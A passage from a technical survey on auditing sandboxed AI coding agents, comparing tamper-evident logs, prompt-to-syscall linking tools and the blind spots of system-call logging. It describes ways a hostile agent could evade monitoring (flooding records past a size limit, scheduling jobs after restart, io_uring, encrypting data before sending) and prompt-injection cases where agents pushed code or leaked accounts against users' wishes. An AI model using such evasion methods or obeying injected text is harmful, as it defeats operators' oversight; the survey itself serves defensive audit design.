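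### What survives a takeover of the Airlock machine

An attacker who controls only the workload machine has no access to the agent ledger. *Airlock* also covers an attacker who then takes over the Airlock machine, including its stored records and the key it uses to write to the outside ledger. That attacker can add entries but not change old ones.

| Record | After the takeover |
|---|---|
| Anchored, with its text in the outside entry | Survives, even if the attacker deletes the local copy |
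| Anchored, but left out of the entry because of the size limit | Any change is detectable; if the attacker deletes the local copy, only the count and the sandbox's identity remain |
| New HTTPS connection opened before the takeover | Already anchored, so it cannot be missing from the log |
| File access, plain HTTP request or name lookup from the last few seconds | May be lost or altered if it was not yet anchored |
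| Anything written after the takeover | No guarantee |

The size limit could matter in ordinary use. The package installer in the running example creates 200 library files. If each record took 200 bytes and all fell into one window, they would need about five times the space available. A hostile AI agent could create many files just before opening a sensitive one, so that the record of opening it was left out of the outside entry. To delete the local copy of that record, the agent would also have to take over the Airlock machine.

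The outside ledger does not show when the takeover happened either, because an attacker with the Airlock machine's key can keep sending ordinary-looking entries, including heartbeats. The auditor knows that entries from before the takeover are intact, but has to date the takeover from other evidence.

### Attestation and its limits

The key shows who wrote an entry but not what software the writer was running. The agent ledger therefore starts its chain with the Airlock machine's attestation token, a hardware-signed statement of the software and configuration the machine booted with. The token includes a hash of the key's certificate and a hash that identifies the current boot, and every later entry identifies the same boot. If someone copied a genuine token to the start of a forged chain, the key or the boot would not match.

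A verifier can therefore tell which software wrote the records and which policies that software enforced. *Airlock* gives the example of a booking website that checks whether a request comes from an AI agent confined under a known policy.

However, attestation can't show whether an attacker has since taken over the machine, because the hardware measures (hashes) only the initial state. Suppose an attacker exploits a bug in the file backend an hour after that measurement and changes the program in memory. The measurement stays the same, so a token requested after the attack would prove that the statement is recent but would still list the approved software. *Airlock* says that attestation does not prove that "measured software remains uncompromised". Attestation also doesn't show that the approved software was free of bugs.

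### Tracekit Box

Tracekit Box, which Ghosh published in October 2026, instead relies on a separate signing program. Each job runs in a microVM with no network card. Commands from the host, outgoing connections and file changes all pass through a daemon, a background program on the host. The daemon sends the signer a request to approve each action before it happens, and the signer records its decision. The microVM cannot reach the signer or its key.

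The signer also signs *observations*, which are events it does not decide on, such as the use of a login credential. Each observation is labelled as trusted if it comes from Tracekit Box itself, or untrusted if it derives from something the guest sent. Auditors need this label because a valid signature on an untrusted observation doesn't make its content true. The exported log contains only a keyed digest of each observation's content, so a reader can check the observation's position in the log and that nobody changed it, but can't read the content from the log alone.

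At the end of a job, the operator exports the log and a second file that lists the keys to trust. Anyone with both files can check the signatures, the hash chain and a signed Merkle root offline. In the published demonstration, all 102 records passed verification. Tracekit Box stops the job if it can't save a record it treats as essential, and refuses all further commands and connections if the signer stops responding.

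How much a valid log proves depends on who could have used the signing key. Ghosh compares three arrangements on an operator's own machine:

| Where the signer runs | Who could forge records |
|---|---|
| Under the same user account as the daemon | Any process of that user on the host |
| Under its own account on the same host | The host's administrator, or anyone who controls the signer's account |
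| Under its own account, with a witness on another machine that countersigns the Merkle root | The same people, but the witness would expose a rewrite of anything it had already countersigned |

All the logs that Ghosh reports come from the weakest arrangement, which has no witness. Tracekit Box can't yet use a signer on another machine, so an attacker who took over the host could sign a completely false history. But if an attacker took over the Airlock machine, the anchored entries would remain intact. Tracekit Box's logs also contain no proof that a real Tracekit Box produced them, whereas Airlock's attestation token identifies the software that wrote its records. However, Airlock needs special hardware and an outside service, while Tracekit Box runs on an ordinary Linux machine with virtualization.

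Tracekit Box does have an advantage before an action takes place, because it blocks all name lookups from the microVM and requires the signer's approval before every connection, including plain HTTP. But it records file changes only when the operator copies them back to the project, so it doesn't record which files a program reads inside the microVM.

### False and missing records

Tamper evidence applies only to the records that the logger wrote. Zhao's two histories of the same week showed that a signature can't reveal an email that never entered the log. Zhao also proves that anchoring can't reveal it, because the omission leaves the digests in the outside store unchanged. Even if a mail gateway reveals the missing email, the auditor may not know why the log lacks it. The AI agent may have sent it by a path that nobody logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used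 the same account.

A single authentic record can show that an AI agent broke a rule. To show that the agent never broke one, an auditor needs both an intact log and evidence that the log covers every relevant action.

The practical way to check a log is to compare it with a record kept by a different writer. Dai and colleagues kept a log outside the harness and compared it with the harness's own transcript. Items found only in the outside log were omissions from the transcript, and items found only in the transcript were inventions or rewrites. This comparison caught all 28 false transcripts that the harness's own hash chain had accepted.

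The host layer's log can be used to check an AI agent's transcript, but checking the host layer's log requires a record from another system. Airlock's connection and egress records can't serve this purpose, because an attacker who takes over the Airlock machine controls both. In the running example, the git server's records can confirm the push, and those of a company's package index can confirm the download. If the agent only reads a file, there is usually no record of it elsewhere, so the auditor has to rely on the host layer alone.

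## Can the records be tied to what the agent was asked to do?

A complete and unaltered log can show that `git` connected to a remote host, but not whether the developer wanted it to. Suppose that on Monday the developer in the running example writes "fix the failing test and push the fix", and the AI agent does both. On Tuesday the developer writes "fix the failing test, I'll push it myself". This time the downloaded package contains a contributor guide that tells readers to push every fix immediately. The agent reads the guide and pushes. An invented log in the same format as before would contain these lines on both days:

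```
E execve   61 bash   /usr/bin/git  args: git push
X openat   63 ssh    /home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519  result 4
E connect  63 ssh    198.51.100.30 port 22
```

The difference between Monday and Tuesday is in the text the model read. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a deleted file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a poisoned document may have led the model to it. Rules about system calls don't help either, because an instruction hidden in a tool's reply is well-formed data and violates no system-call policy (*AgentKernel*, 2026).

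To tie the push to a request, an auditor must link the system call to the model output that led to it, and that output to some text in the model's input. The output and the input are both in the traffic between the harness and the model, and the input at each step normally contains the user's task and the history of earlier actions and results. A recorder that captured Tuesday's last request to the model before the push would have both the developer's sentence and the contributor guide, unless the harness had shortened the history to save space.

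AgentSight and AgentLoupe capture this traffic and connect it to system calls in different ways. Agent-Warden does not use the traffic and follows only the agent's effects through processes and files.

### AgentSight: matching two streams of events

AgentSight, the 2025 monitor by Zheng and colleagues, works in four steps:

1. It captures the model traffic. The harness encrypts this traffic, so AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the functions in the encryption library that send and receive data. At those points the text is readable. Models often send a reply in many small pieces, which AgentSight reassembles.
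2. It captures process starts, file accesses and network connections in the kernel. A filter there keeps only events from the AI agent and its descendants.
3. It matches the two streams by ancestry, time and arguments. It checks whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in a system call.
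4. It sends the merged trace to a second language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

In the earlier log, the shell created process 57 at 10:02:14.020 and loaded the package installer two milliseconds later. If the model's reply containing the command `pip install tomlkit` had arrived at 10:02:13.900, all three signals would agree. The installer connected to the package index about a second after the reply, outside the window, but ancestry still ties that connection to process 57.

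Tying records to a reply is harder when the reply only contains a command to run a script that the agent wrote earlier, because the files and hosts named in the script don't appear in the reply. It is also harder when several agents work in parallel, because two replies can arrive within the same half second.

Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. The most relevant to auditing is the prompt injection described earlier, in which an agent sent out the system's list of user accounts. The second language model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. In another case, it detected that a research agent was stuck in a loop, calling a web search tool with the wrong arguments. In the last case, six coding agents worked on one project, and AgentSight's 3,153 merged events showed that some agents were waiting for others or retrying because of locked files. The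 merged trace was useful for finding problems in these cases, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure how many of the individual matches were correct.

A second language model also makes it hard to tell evidence from a good guess. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 cases from saved runs of an agent in a simulated bank. In one case the agent read a bill, paid the account listed on it and gave its source as "in-3". Only a separate table showed that "in-3" meant the bill. The researchers removed this table and asked two language models which record the agent had cited. In 28 cases the answer depended on the missing table, so the right response was that the evidence was insufficient. One of the models, Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of them.

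In 22 of those 26 cases, Sonnet's answer matched the full records. But an auditor with only the reduced log could not have separated the 22 correct guesses from the other four. Both models gave more supported answers once they had the table. The experiment used citations in agent logs, not system calls, but AgentSight's second model might also guess when a link is missing. Recording links when the events happen is safer than having a model infer them afterwards.

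### AgentLoupe: a label that travels

Matching records by time and process ancestry fails completely when the effect comes much later. Suppose an AI agent writes a script, adds it to the system's schedule and exits, and the scheduler starts the script an hour later. The scheduler does not descend from the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards its events. The delay is also thousands of times longer than the matching window.

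Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe for such cases. It also reads the model traffic through probes on the encryption library, but it recognises prompts inside the kernel by searching for keywords. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, the kernel gives the sending thread a number, called a chain identifier, which acts as a label. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

| Event | Effect on the label |
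|---|---|
| A labelled process creates a child | The child inherits the label |
| A labelled process writes to a file | The file gets the label |
| A process opens a labelled file | The process gets the label |
| A process executes a labelled file | The process gets the label |
| A labelled process connects or sends data through a socket | The socket gets the label and passes it to the process that receives the data |

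AgentLoupe keeps the labels in tables in the kernel and doesn't change the files. It identifies a file by its inode, the kernel's record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove the label. Every logged event includes the current label, so grouping the log by label gives the actions that followed from a prompt.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, an agent installed a scheduled job that opened a network connection after the agent had exited. AgentLoupe logged 165 entries and traced the connection through the script to the model traffic that had produced it. In the second, one session wrote an instruction into a file that coding agents read when they start. A later session read the file and, after an ordinary request from its user, ran a command the user had not asked for. AgentLoupe logged 126 entries under two labels and linked the sessions through the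 file.

Bao and colleagues describe the label as identifying one interaction with the model, but a new label begins only with an independent prompt, so several interactions can share one. In the scheduled-job test, five interactions shared a label, and an auditor would still have to use the recorded times and arguments to decide which of the five produced the script.

Bao and colleagues have also not measured how often AgentLoupe adds a false link or misses a real one, and they list this as future work. They did not run AgentSight on the two attacks under the same conditions either. They infer from AgentSight's design that it would miss the links, though their argument is convincing for a process outside the agent's family tree. AgentLoupe also passes each group of events to a language model that rates the risk, and nobody has measured how accurate those ratings are.

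### Agent-Warden: four rules and no prompts

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, leave out the model traffic and do not try to infer intent. Agent-Warden marks the AI agent's process and spreads the mark by four rules:

- **Process creation:** a child inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark when it loads a new program.
- **Writing:** a marked process that successfully writes to a file marks the file.
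- **Reading:** a process that successfully reads from a marked file becomes marked.
- **Exit:** when a marked child process ends, its parent becomes marked.

The exit rule is for short-lived helper processes, whose results often return to the parent by a route that Agent-Warden doesn't observe. Agent-Warden spreads a mark only after a file operation succeeds, so a refused write doesn't spread one. AgentLoupe is less strict, because opening a labelled file is enough to spread the label.

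Cui and colleagues write the rules as one equation:

`τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))`

Here `τ(t)` is a row of bits, one for each process and file, where 1 means marked. `C(t)` is a table that represents the event at time t. It contains a single 1, in the row of the source and the column of the destination. The operation `⊗` is matrix multiplication with bits, and `∨` means "or". Together they set the destination's bit to 1 if the source's bit is 1 and leave every other bit unchanged. For a short chain, the bits change as follows:

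| Event | Agent | Script | File | Unrelated program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent starts the script | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The script writes the file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The unrelated program reads the file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once Agent-Warden sets a mark to 1, no event can turn it back to 0. Agent-Warden also logs each step as an edge in a graph, so an auditor can follow the path from an unrelated program back to the agent. But in this scheme, a mark shows only that the agent may have influenced something, not which prompt or model reply was involved.

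The test of causal tracking used a single controlled scenario. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and had another process rename it. A monitoring script that the agent had not started then read the renamed file and wrote to its own log. The researchers compared Agent-Warden with Langfuse, which records events an application reports about itself. The Langfuse trace stopped at the edge of the agent's application, while Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain of events.

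Cui and colleagues ran the scenario 30 times for each combination of two processor types and two ways of storing the marks. All 120 runs gave the expected graph. The researchers had written the scenario to produce this chain, so the result shows that the rules work reliably in one case, but not how many false links they would create during a day of ordinary coding.

The marks are also temporary. In one storage method, a file's mark lasts only while the kernel keeps the file's inode in memory. Agent-Warden preserved a link to a read that happened tens of seconds after the agent's main work ended, but the mark disappears if the machine restarts or the kernel reclaims the memory. AgentLoupe's tables are also in kernel memory, so a restart would presumably clear them. An attacker might therefore break the link by scheduling a job to run after the next restart.

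### Too many links

Investigators were linking system events long before AI agents existed. King and Chen, in *Backtracking Intrusions*, built a tool that starts from a suspicious file and finds the files and processes that could have affected it. The difficulty is that a great many things could have affected it. Suppose the agent in the running example starts a build server, which keeps running and handles files from three separate prompts:

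```
prompt 1 -> settings.ini --+                   +--> app.zip
                           |                   |
prompt 2 -> helper.py    --+--> build server --+
                           |                   |
prompt 3 -> notes.md     --+                   +--> report.html
```

The server reads all three files and then writes the two on the right. Suppose `app.zip` depends only on `helper.py`, and `report.html` only on `notes.md`. System calls don't show how data moves inside the server, so a cautious rule has to link each output to every earlier input. That gives six links, of which two are correct. With 30 inputs and 20 outputs, it would give 600. Any program that later read `report.html` would inherit links to all three prompts and pass them on. This growth of false links is called dependency explosion.

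Lee, Zhang and Xu give a realistic example in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*. A user clicked a link in a phishing email, and the browser downloaded a malicious program. The log connected the browser to 225 network connections, only one of which had delivered the program. Choosing the connection closest in time to the file write wrongly identified Google as the source, because the browser handled several pages at once and delayed writing the file. The browser used 21 harmless connections between visiting the malicious page and writing the file.

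One solution is to split a long-running program into units, each of which handles one email, page or request. All 94 long-running programs examined had a main loop that made this possible. In a phishing case, splitting the browser and the email program reduced the graph from 354 links to 23, and the phishing email could still be identified. However, the method requires modifying each program to record where a unit begins, and doing this for every tool an AI agent might install is impractical.

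AgentLoupe applies a similar idea to the harness, which is also a long-running program with many inputs. Each new prompt starts a new label instead of inheriting the old one. If the session has already loaded a labelled instruction file, AgentLoupe adds a cross-reference between the labels, so the auditor can see the file's influence while the two groups of events stay separate. It also prevents older labels from replacing newer ones and labels from crossing directly between sessions. Operators can set labels to expire and can exclude particular sources of noise.

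These measures don't solve the build server's problem, because a process appears to have only one current label under the rules Bao and colleagues describe. If the server opened the three files in order, it and both outputs would end up with the label of prompt 3. That label would be right for `report.html`, but `app.zip` would have a false link to prompt 3 and no direct link to prompt 2. An auditor could find the earlier file accesses in the log, but would still have to choose among several possible inputs.

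AgentSight doesn't carry links through files, so it mostly avoids dependency explosion but misses delayed effects. Agent-Warden allows extra links to avoid losing real ones, and its exit rule can spread them quickly. If the developer runs `cat` on a file that the agent wrote, the reading rule marks `cat`. When `cat` exits, the exit rule marks the developer's shell, and every command the developer then runs in that shell is marked too.

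Another approach is to let each process collect labels, as *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does to enforce rules such as "data read from `.env` must not reach the network". The system never removes labels as they spread normally, so a long session can make almost everything look suspicious. To limit this, it continues the work in a new process that drops the accumulated labels but keeps safety labels from a higher authority. That is reasonable for enforcing a rule, but the reset breaks the chain of labels, so an auditor would need a record of it.

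All these methods also depend on correct system records. In *Minding the Gap*, Kimm, Mishra and Sekar examined a widely used set of security logs and found about 159,000 files and 11,600 processes that the records did not properly identify, so links through them were lost. The logs also contained false connections, because data seemed to flow between two users' programs if one wrote to a terminal and the other later read from a terminal with the same name. Coding agents run many commands through terminals and pipes, so a system that labels these needs to identify them carefully. Agent-Warden avoids the terminal problem by marking only regular files.

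### Linking from outside the guest

AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden all run in the kernel that serves the agent. This works for an agent in a container, but for one in a virtual machine they would have to run inside the guest, where they would have the same weakness as AgentSpy. A host layer outside the guest can use the same basic method, but it needs another way to read the model traffic and has less information about processes.

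The host's proxy is the natural place to record model traffic. Docker's proxy and Airlock's supervisor already handle HTTP requests in readable form when they insert credentials. If one of them also holds the key for the model provider, the agent can't get a reply from that account without going through it. The proxy can then save each prompt and reply outside the guest. As with Sandlock, the guest has to trust the proxy's certificate, unless the harness sends its requests in a form the proxy can read. The saved prompts are as sensitive as a log of file contents.

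How well the host layer can track processes depends on which system calls it handles. gVisor's Sentry reports process creation, file accesses and connections, so a monitoring process outside the sandbox could apply AgentLoupe's rules to those reports. A host layer like Ostia's, which handles opening files but not reading them, could use AgentLoupe's rule for opened files but not Agent-Warden's rule for successful reads. It would also have to count any file opened for writing as changed.

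With a virtual machine, the host may be unable to trust the guest kernel's report of which process made a request. It then has to treat the whole guest as a single process, which brings back dependency explosion on a larger scale, because every file and reply that entered the guest could have influenced everything that left it. The host can still keep labels for shared files on its own disk, where they would survive a restart.

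The proxy can use the timing of the agent's loop to narrow down which command produced a record. If it receives a reply at 10:02:13.9 and the next request, with the command's output, at 10:02:19.0, the file requests and connections between those times probably came from the command in that reply. This works better for slow commands than a fixed half-second window. It still fails for background processes, scheduled jobs and several agents sharing a guest. Starting a new guest for each task would at least keep the records of different tasks separate.

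It is better to run the harness outside the guest and only its tools inside. The host then receives the model's reply, numbers each tool call and starts the command itself, so it can record which reply led to which command without matching them afterwards. In gVisor, the host can follow the command's descendants through the Sentry's records. With a virtual machine, it can keep the records of different commands separate by running one command at a time or using separate guests.

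*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime on the host that handles both model calls and the agent's operations. It saves a record of each external operation before starting it, and links that record to the model call, the permission and the outcome. If the system crashes partway through, the record shows the outcome as unknown. The links are explicit, so an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct them from timestamps. But Agent libOS doesn't provide a kernel-level sandbox, and it can start native programs under the host's account. An operator would also need system-call records to follow what those programs do.

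### What happened, what came before it, and why

*HANSARD* (2026) separates three questions that investigations often mix up: what happened, what caused it, and who is responsible. An auditor can use the host layer's log to establish what happened, for the operations it records. If the auditor also has the model traffic, they can often find out which interaction preceded an action. The link is strongest when the host itself started the tool call. A label is weaker evidence because it may have spread too far, and a match based on time or similar text is only a well-founded guess.

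An auditor can sometimes establish whether the user asked for an action more easily than why the model chose it. On Tuesday, the developer's message in the captured traffic rules out a push, so the auditor can conclude, without knowing what influenced the agent, that it acted against the request. Many requests are less clear. For example, a person who writes only "fix the failing test" may or may not want the agent to install packages.

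Standing instructions cause the same difficulty. Zheng, Wu and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. About 17% concerned only matters such as reasoning or style. Checking another 38% required looking at file contents, 29% could be checked from a single system event, and 16% depended on several events, such as "run the tests before committing". Among the rules with an observable effect, 74% could not be applied from their wording alone. For example, an auditor has to know which command runs the tests in that project, or whether the user approved an exception during the task.

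It is harder to establish why the agent acted, because its own explanation is poor evidence. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AttriGuard* that a misled model can invent a harmless reason for its action. Their defence instead tests each proposed tool call by rerunning the model on the same history with the instructions in outside content weakened. If the call disappears, the outside content probably caused it. This stopped every standard attack in their tests, but 6.6% of attacks succeeded against one model when the attacker could adapt to the defence. An auditor with the captured traffic could test Tuesday's push in a similar way by removing the contributor guide and rerunning the step many times. If the model pushed with the guide but hardly ever without it, that would be good evidence that the guide caused the push.

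But outside data can influence an action that the user authorised. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying her account number, so the agent has to look it up. The researchers built 24 pairs of cases in which the action stayed the same and only the source of one detail changed, from the user's message to a legitimate tool. They then removed each source to estimate how much it supported the action. By this measure, the harmless change made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs. On average, it shifted the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one did. An auditor who treated outside influence as proof of wrongdoing would therefore flag many legitimate actions.

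Even complete records may not give a single explanation. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the AI agent OpenClaw, found that several model providers return only summaries of the model's reasoning, so an investigator sees only what the provider chose to release. A model can also respond differently to the same input. The study therefore sorts actions into four groups: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent on its own, or indeterminate. Monday's push belongs in the first group. If the developer had said nothing about pushing and the auditor had only the system calls, it would belong in the indeterminate group.

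## What does a log of system calls miss?

An auditor can see Monday's push in the system call log but can't tell from the calls alone whether the developer asked for it. Other actions leave no usable record at the point where the host intercepts requests, even if the recorder drops nothing and nobody tampers with it. The program may not need a system call for the action, or the guest's kernel may handle the call without involving the host. The record may also lack the detail that matters, or the action may happen on another machine. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a few of the gaps can't be closed.

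### Access without a call for each operation

**Mapped files.** A program can use the call `mmap` to map a file into its memory. The file's contents then appear at a range of memory addresses, and the program reads or changes them with ordinary processor instructions. `git` reads its archives of past versions this way. In the same invented log format as before:

```
X openat   61 git   .git/objects/pack/pack-7f3a.pack  result 4
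X mmap     61 git   fd 4  length 48230400  read-only
X close    61 git   fd 4
```

After these three lines, `git` can read any part of the file until it exits without adding entries to the log. The mapping remains after `close`, so `close` does not mark the end of access. When a program first touches a page of the mapping (usually 4,096 bytes), the processor interrupts it so that the kernel can load the data, and an eBPF recorder could log that interruption. Later accesses to the same page normally cause no interruption.

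A log of system calls doesn't show changes made to a file through a shared memory mapping, but the `openat` record limits what can have happened, because the kernel allows such changes only if the program opened the file for both reading and writing. An auditor can count every writable shared mapping as a write, though this will include some files that never changed. The host layer can also refuse writable shared mappings, because the arguments of `mmap` are plain numbers that even a seccomp filter can check. Refusing them breaks some ordinary software, such as the SQLite database, which uses a shared mapping to coordinate processes in one of its common modes. Refusing every mapping is not practical, since Linux uses mappings to load programs' libraries.

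A host layer outside a virtual machine can log slightly more than system calls. The guest's kernel has to fetch the contents of a shared file before a program can use them, so the file device normally gets a read request the first time a program uses each part of the file.

**Shared memory.** Two processes can pass data through shared memory that has no ordinary file behind it. The log records that both obtained access, but not what they exchanged or in which direction. AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden would miss such a transfer because their rules follow data only through files and, in AgentLoupe's case, sockets. Treating all processes that share memory as one process avoids missed links but adds false ones. The gap matters less for a host layer outside a virtual machine, because data still has to leave the virtual machine to reach the host's files or the network.

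A recorder that intercepts only `openat` and `connect` misses files opened and connections made through **io_uring**, a Linux facility that speeds up programs that do a lot of input and output. The program and the kernel share two queues in memory. The program writes requests into one, such as opening a file or connecting to an address, and the kernel puts the results in the other. One system call can submit many requests. In one mode, a kernel thread watches the request queue, so the program can submit requests without a system call.

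Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, explains that seccomp can't solve this because the details a filter would need are in the shared queue, where seccomp doesn't look. Container software that depended on filtering therefore had to refuse `io_uring_setup`, the call that creates the queues. An administrator can also disable io_uring for a whole machine, though it is enabled by default. According to the documentation in Google's kernel patch *io_uring*, the setting that stops unprivileged processes from creating queues leaves existing ones usable, so the operator should apply it before the AI agent starts. Refusing io_uring slows programs that can fall back on ordinary calls and makes the others fail.

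Linux 7.0 added Axboe's io_uring filters as an alternative. Torvalds merged them in February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.h*. They run on each request after the kernel has copied its data, which avoids the check-to-use race, and child processes inherit them. But they help more with blocking than with logging. Linux man-pages' *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* lists the fields a filter can inspect, which include the flags and permissions for opening a file and the type of a new socket, but no file path or network address. A filter also can't pass a request to a supervisor, because it can only allow or deny it.

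An operator who needs names should therefore still block io_uring or log at the kernel's internal security checks, which also apply to files opened through io_uring. Houssel and colleagues recommend logging there for other reasons. In a virtual machine, the guest's kernel handles the io_uring queues, and the resulting file requests and connections reach the host in the usual form.

### Caching

The kernel in a virtual machine can answer repeated reads from its own cache without sending a request to the host, so a host layer that logs file requests misses those reads. An eBPF observer in that kernel would record every read, because the program makes the call whether or not the data is in the cache.

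*Airlock* also lets the guest's kernel collect writes in memory and send them to the Airlock machine later, so that the kernel doesn't have to send a request for every `write`. As a result, the ledger can be late or incomplete. If a program writes a line and replaces it before the kernel sends the data, the Airlock machine receives only the replacement. The ledger can also be out of order. For example, if a program changes a file and then opens a connection, the ledger may receive the connection first.

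The remedy is to send each write to the host immediately. Airlock's experiments give some idea of how much this slows writes, though in them the program also waited until the data was safely on disk. For small writes, the median delay was 2.5 times that of a virtual machine with its own disk, and throughput was 35% lower. The comparison machine also waited for the disk after every write, so the slowdown relative to ordinary delayed writes would be greater. For most audits it is probably better to accept late records and not rely on the order of writes and connections within a few seconds of each other.

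Programs also have their own caches. If the package installer saved a library last week, it can install that library today without contacting the index, and the log correctly shows no connection. An auditor checking that all packages come from the company's index, as its rule requires, would need last week's log. In Docker's sandboxes, installed packages and other contents of the microVM persist across restarts, so this can happen in normal use. Starting each task with a new guest avoids the problem, but the agent then has to download everything again.

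### What a connection was for

A log can show that a program connected to `api.github.com` and sent 3,000 bytes. The program may have commented on a bug report or published the company's source code. Encryption hides the difference from any host layer that only relays the connection. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can record it, as follows:

1. The operator adds the proxy's certificate authority to the list that programs in the guest trust.
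2. When a program connects to `api.github.com`, the proxy answers in its place, with a certificate that it has issued for that name.
3. The program encrypts its request for the proxy, which decrypts and records it.
4. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the real server and forwards the request.

The record can then include the operation, the full web address and the data sent. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* gives examples of rules that need this information. Strands Box is an open-source sandbox for AI agents from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, with a network gateway that reads and rewrites web requests. An operator can limit an agent to three Slack messages in ten minutes, or to $100 a day through a payments service. A list of connections can't show whether the agent kept to either limit, because one connection can carry many requests and the payment amount is inside the request.

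A full log creates a privacy risk because it keeps copies of every prompt, password and customer record that the guest sends through the proxy. InfoQ (2026), in an article on Dogwood, the policy language that Strands Box uses, warns that histories of tool calls contain sensitive data and need a retention policy. The operator can also record less. Since July 2026 the MCP specification has required headers that name the method and the tool, so a gateway can log those and discard the arguments, although it still has to decrypt the connection to read the headers. This log would show that the agent called a payment tool, but not whom it paid.

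Decryption also fails for some traffic. Programs that carry their own list of trusted certificates reject the proxy's certificate. In the running example, `git` pushes over SSH, which a proxy for web traffic can't read. The operator could require `git` to use HTTPS.

Even a log of the complete request may not show its effect, because the service that receives it can act elsewhere. Suppose the developer's repository starts an automatic build after each push. The build runs on the git server's machines, with its own credentials and network access, and may publish the software. The host layer records only the push. Airlock explicitly excludes misuse of authorised services from its guarantees. Services that an agent needs are also not always safe to leave open. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic, in an account of its own sandboxes, lists a permitted service, the company's file API, among the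 risks it had missed.

Narrower permissions reduce this gap. Docker's default list of permitted destinations includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models, and Docker advises users to remove entries they don't need. Somebody then has to maintain the list and deal with legitimate requests that fail. The auditor needs a service's own log to find out what the service did. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that AWS can record what an agent does on its own platform, but large companies run agents across several clouds and applications and need to govern them together. Van der Hout doesn't think the industry has fully solved this.

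### Actions outside the guest

Some tools, such as the web search and code execution that model providers offer, run on the provider's servers and not in the guest. When the model uses one, the host layer records only the connection to the provider. If a proxy also saves the model traffic, the auditor may find a report of the search in the reply, but that report comes from the provider. The operator can switch these tools off and supply a search tool that runs in the guest, but this takes extra work and may give worse results.

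The guest's log also doesn't record which files tool servers open on the developer's machine, including servers behind Docker's gateway. Docker tells users to treat these servers as trusted parts of the host. Running each server in its own logged sandbox would record this access, but the operator would have to decide which files and credentials each one needs.

The harness may also run outside the sandbox. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, keeps the agent's main process on the host and gives it a sandbox for running commands. This makes it easier to link model replies to commands, as the previous section explained. But the sandbox's log misses any file that the harness opens directly, so the operator must also record the harness's system calls.

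One sandbox's log doesn't record changes that other sandboxes make to a shared folder. Docker Sandboxes, for example, can let several sandboxes share a store of skills. A sandbox with write access can change a script there, and an agent in a second sandbox may later run it. The second sandbox's log would show that the agent read the script, but not who changed it. To find out, an auditor has to search the logs of all the sandboxes that share the store. Making the store read-only for all of them prevents the problem, but agents then can't save improved skills for each other.

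**Direct grants in Strands Box.** Strands Box is the clearest documented case of a sandbox that controls an action without recording it. It is a developer preview for Macs with Apple processors and confines the agent with Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. Shell commands, Python code, calls to MCP tools and network traffic each pass through a checkpoint. Each checkpoint sends the action to a policy engine for approval and writes to a shared history, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier with a different tool. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a file from a folder of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script.

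The operator can also grant files directly in a configuration file, `box.toml`. The operating system then enforces the grant, and the agent's reads and writes of those files don't reach the policy engine or its history. If `box.toml` grants the folder of customer data, the history won't show the agent reading it, and the rule that should block web requests won't be triggered. An auditor who used the history as a log would also wrongly think the agent hadn't read the folder. OpenShell and Sandlock have a similar gap when the kernel approves an operation without involving the supervisor.

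The remedy is to leave sensitive files off the list, so that the agent has to reach them through the shell and Python interpreters. This means trusting more code. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who explained the design, acknowledges that the interpreters and network components are complex and that "more code means more opportunity for bugs". A bug in these components could let an action bypass the policy.

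The gap can also affect the rules that operators write later. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a service that creates policies for Strands Box and shows which recorded calls a new rule would block. If a team supplied only the history from Strands Box, the preview would leave out every use of a directly granted file, so the rule might seem harmless or unnecessary.

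AWS's Rex is stricter, according to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026). The agent writes scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the operating system. Every file or network operation goes through functions that check a policy first, and a refused operation never reaches the kernel. A system-call log would therefore miss the refused attempts, so the operator has to keep Rex's own log. As with WebAssembly, the coverage is complete because the language is restricted. An agent can use Rex to read logs or restart a service, but a coding agent also needs compilers and test runners that weren't written in Rhai.

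A system-call log can also lose detail when an interpreter runs commands itself instead of starting separate programs. Strands Agents offers a shell that runs inside the application's process and includes its own versions of `grep`, `curl` and dozens of other commands. It starts no new process for them, so the log has no `execve` record that names `grep` or `curl`. To know which commands the agent ran, an operator has to record them in the shell.

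### Computation and timing

A process needs system calls only to reach things outside its own memory. Between reading a file and sending data, it can compress, encrypt or rearrange what it read without making any. If a program reads a login key and then sends encrypted data to a permitted server, even a log with the full contents of both operations may not show whether the message contained the key. Intercepting calls at a different point on the host would not fix this, because the process makes no call while it transforms the data. Airlock's designers say it does not provide a complete trace of the agent's computations.

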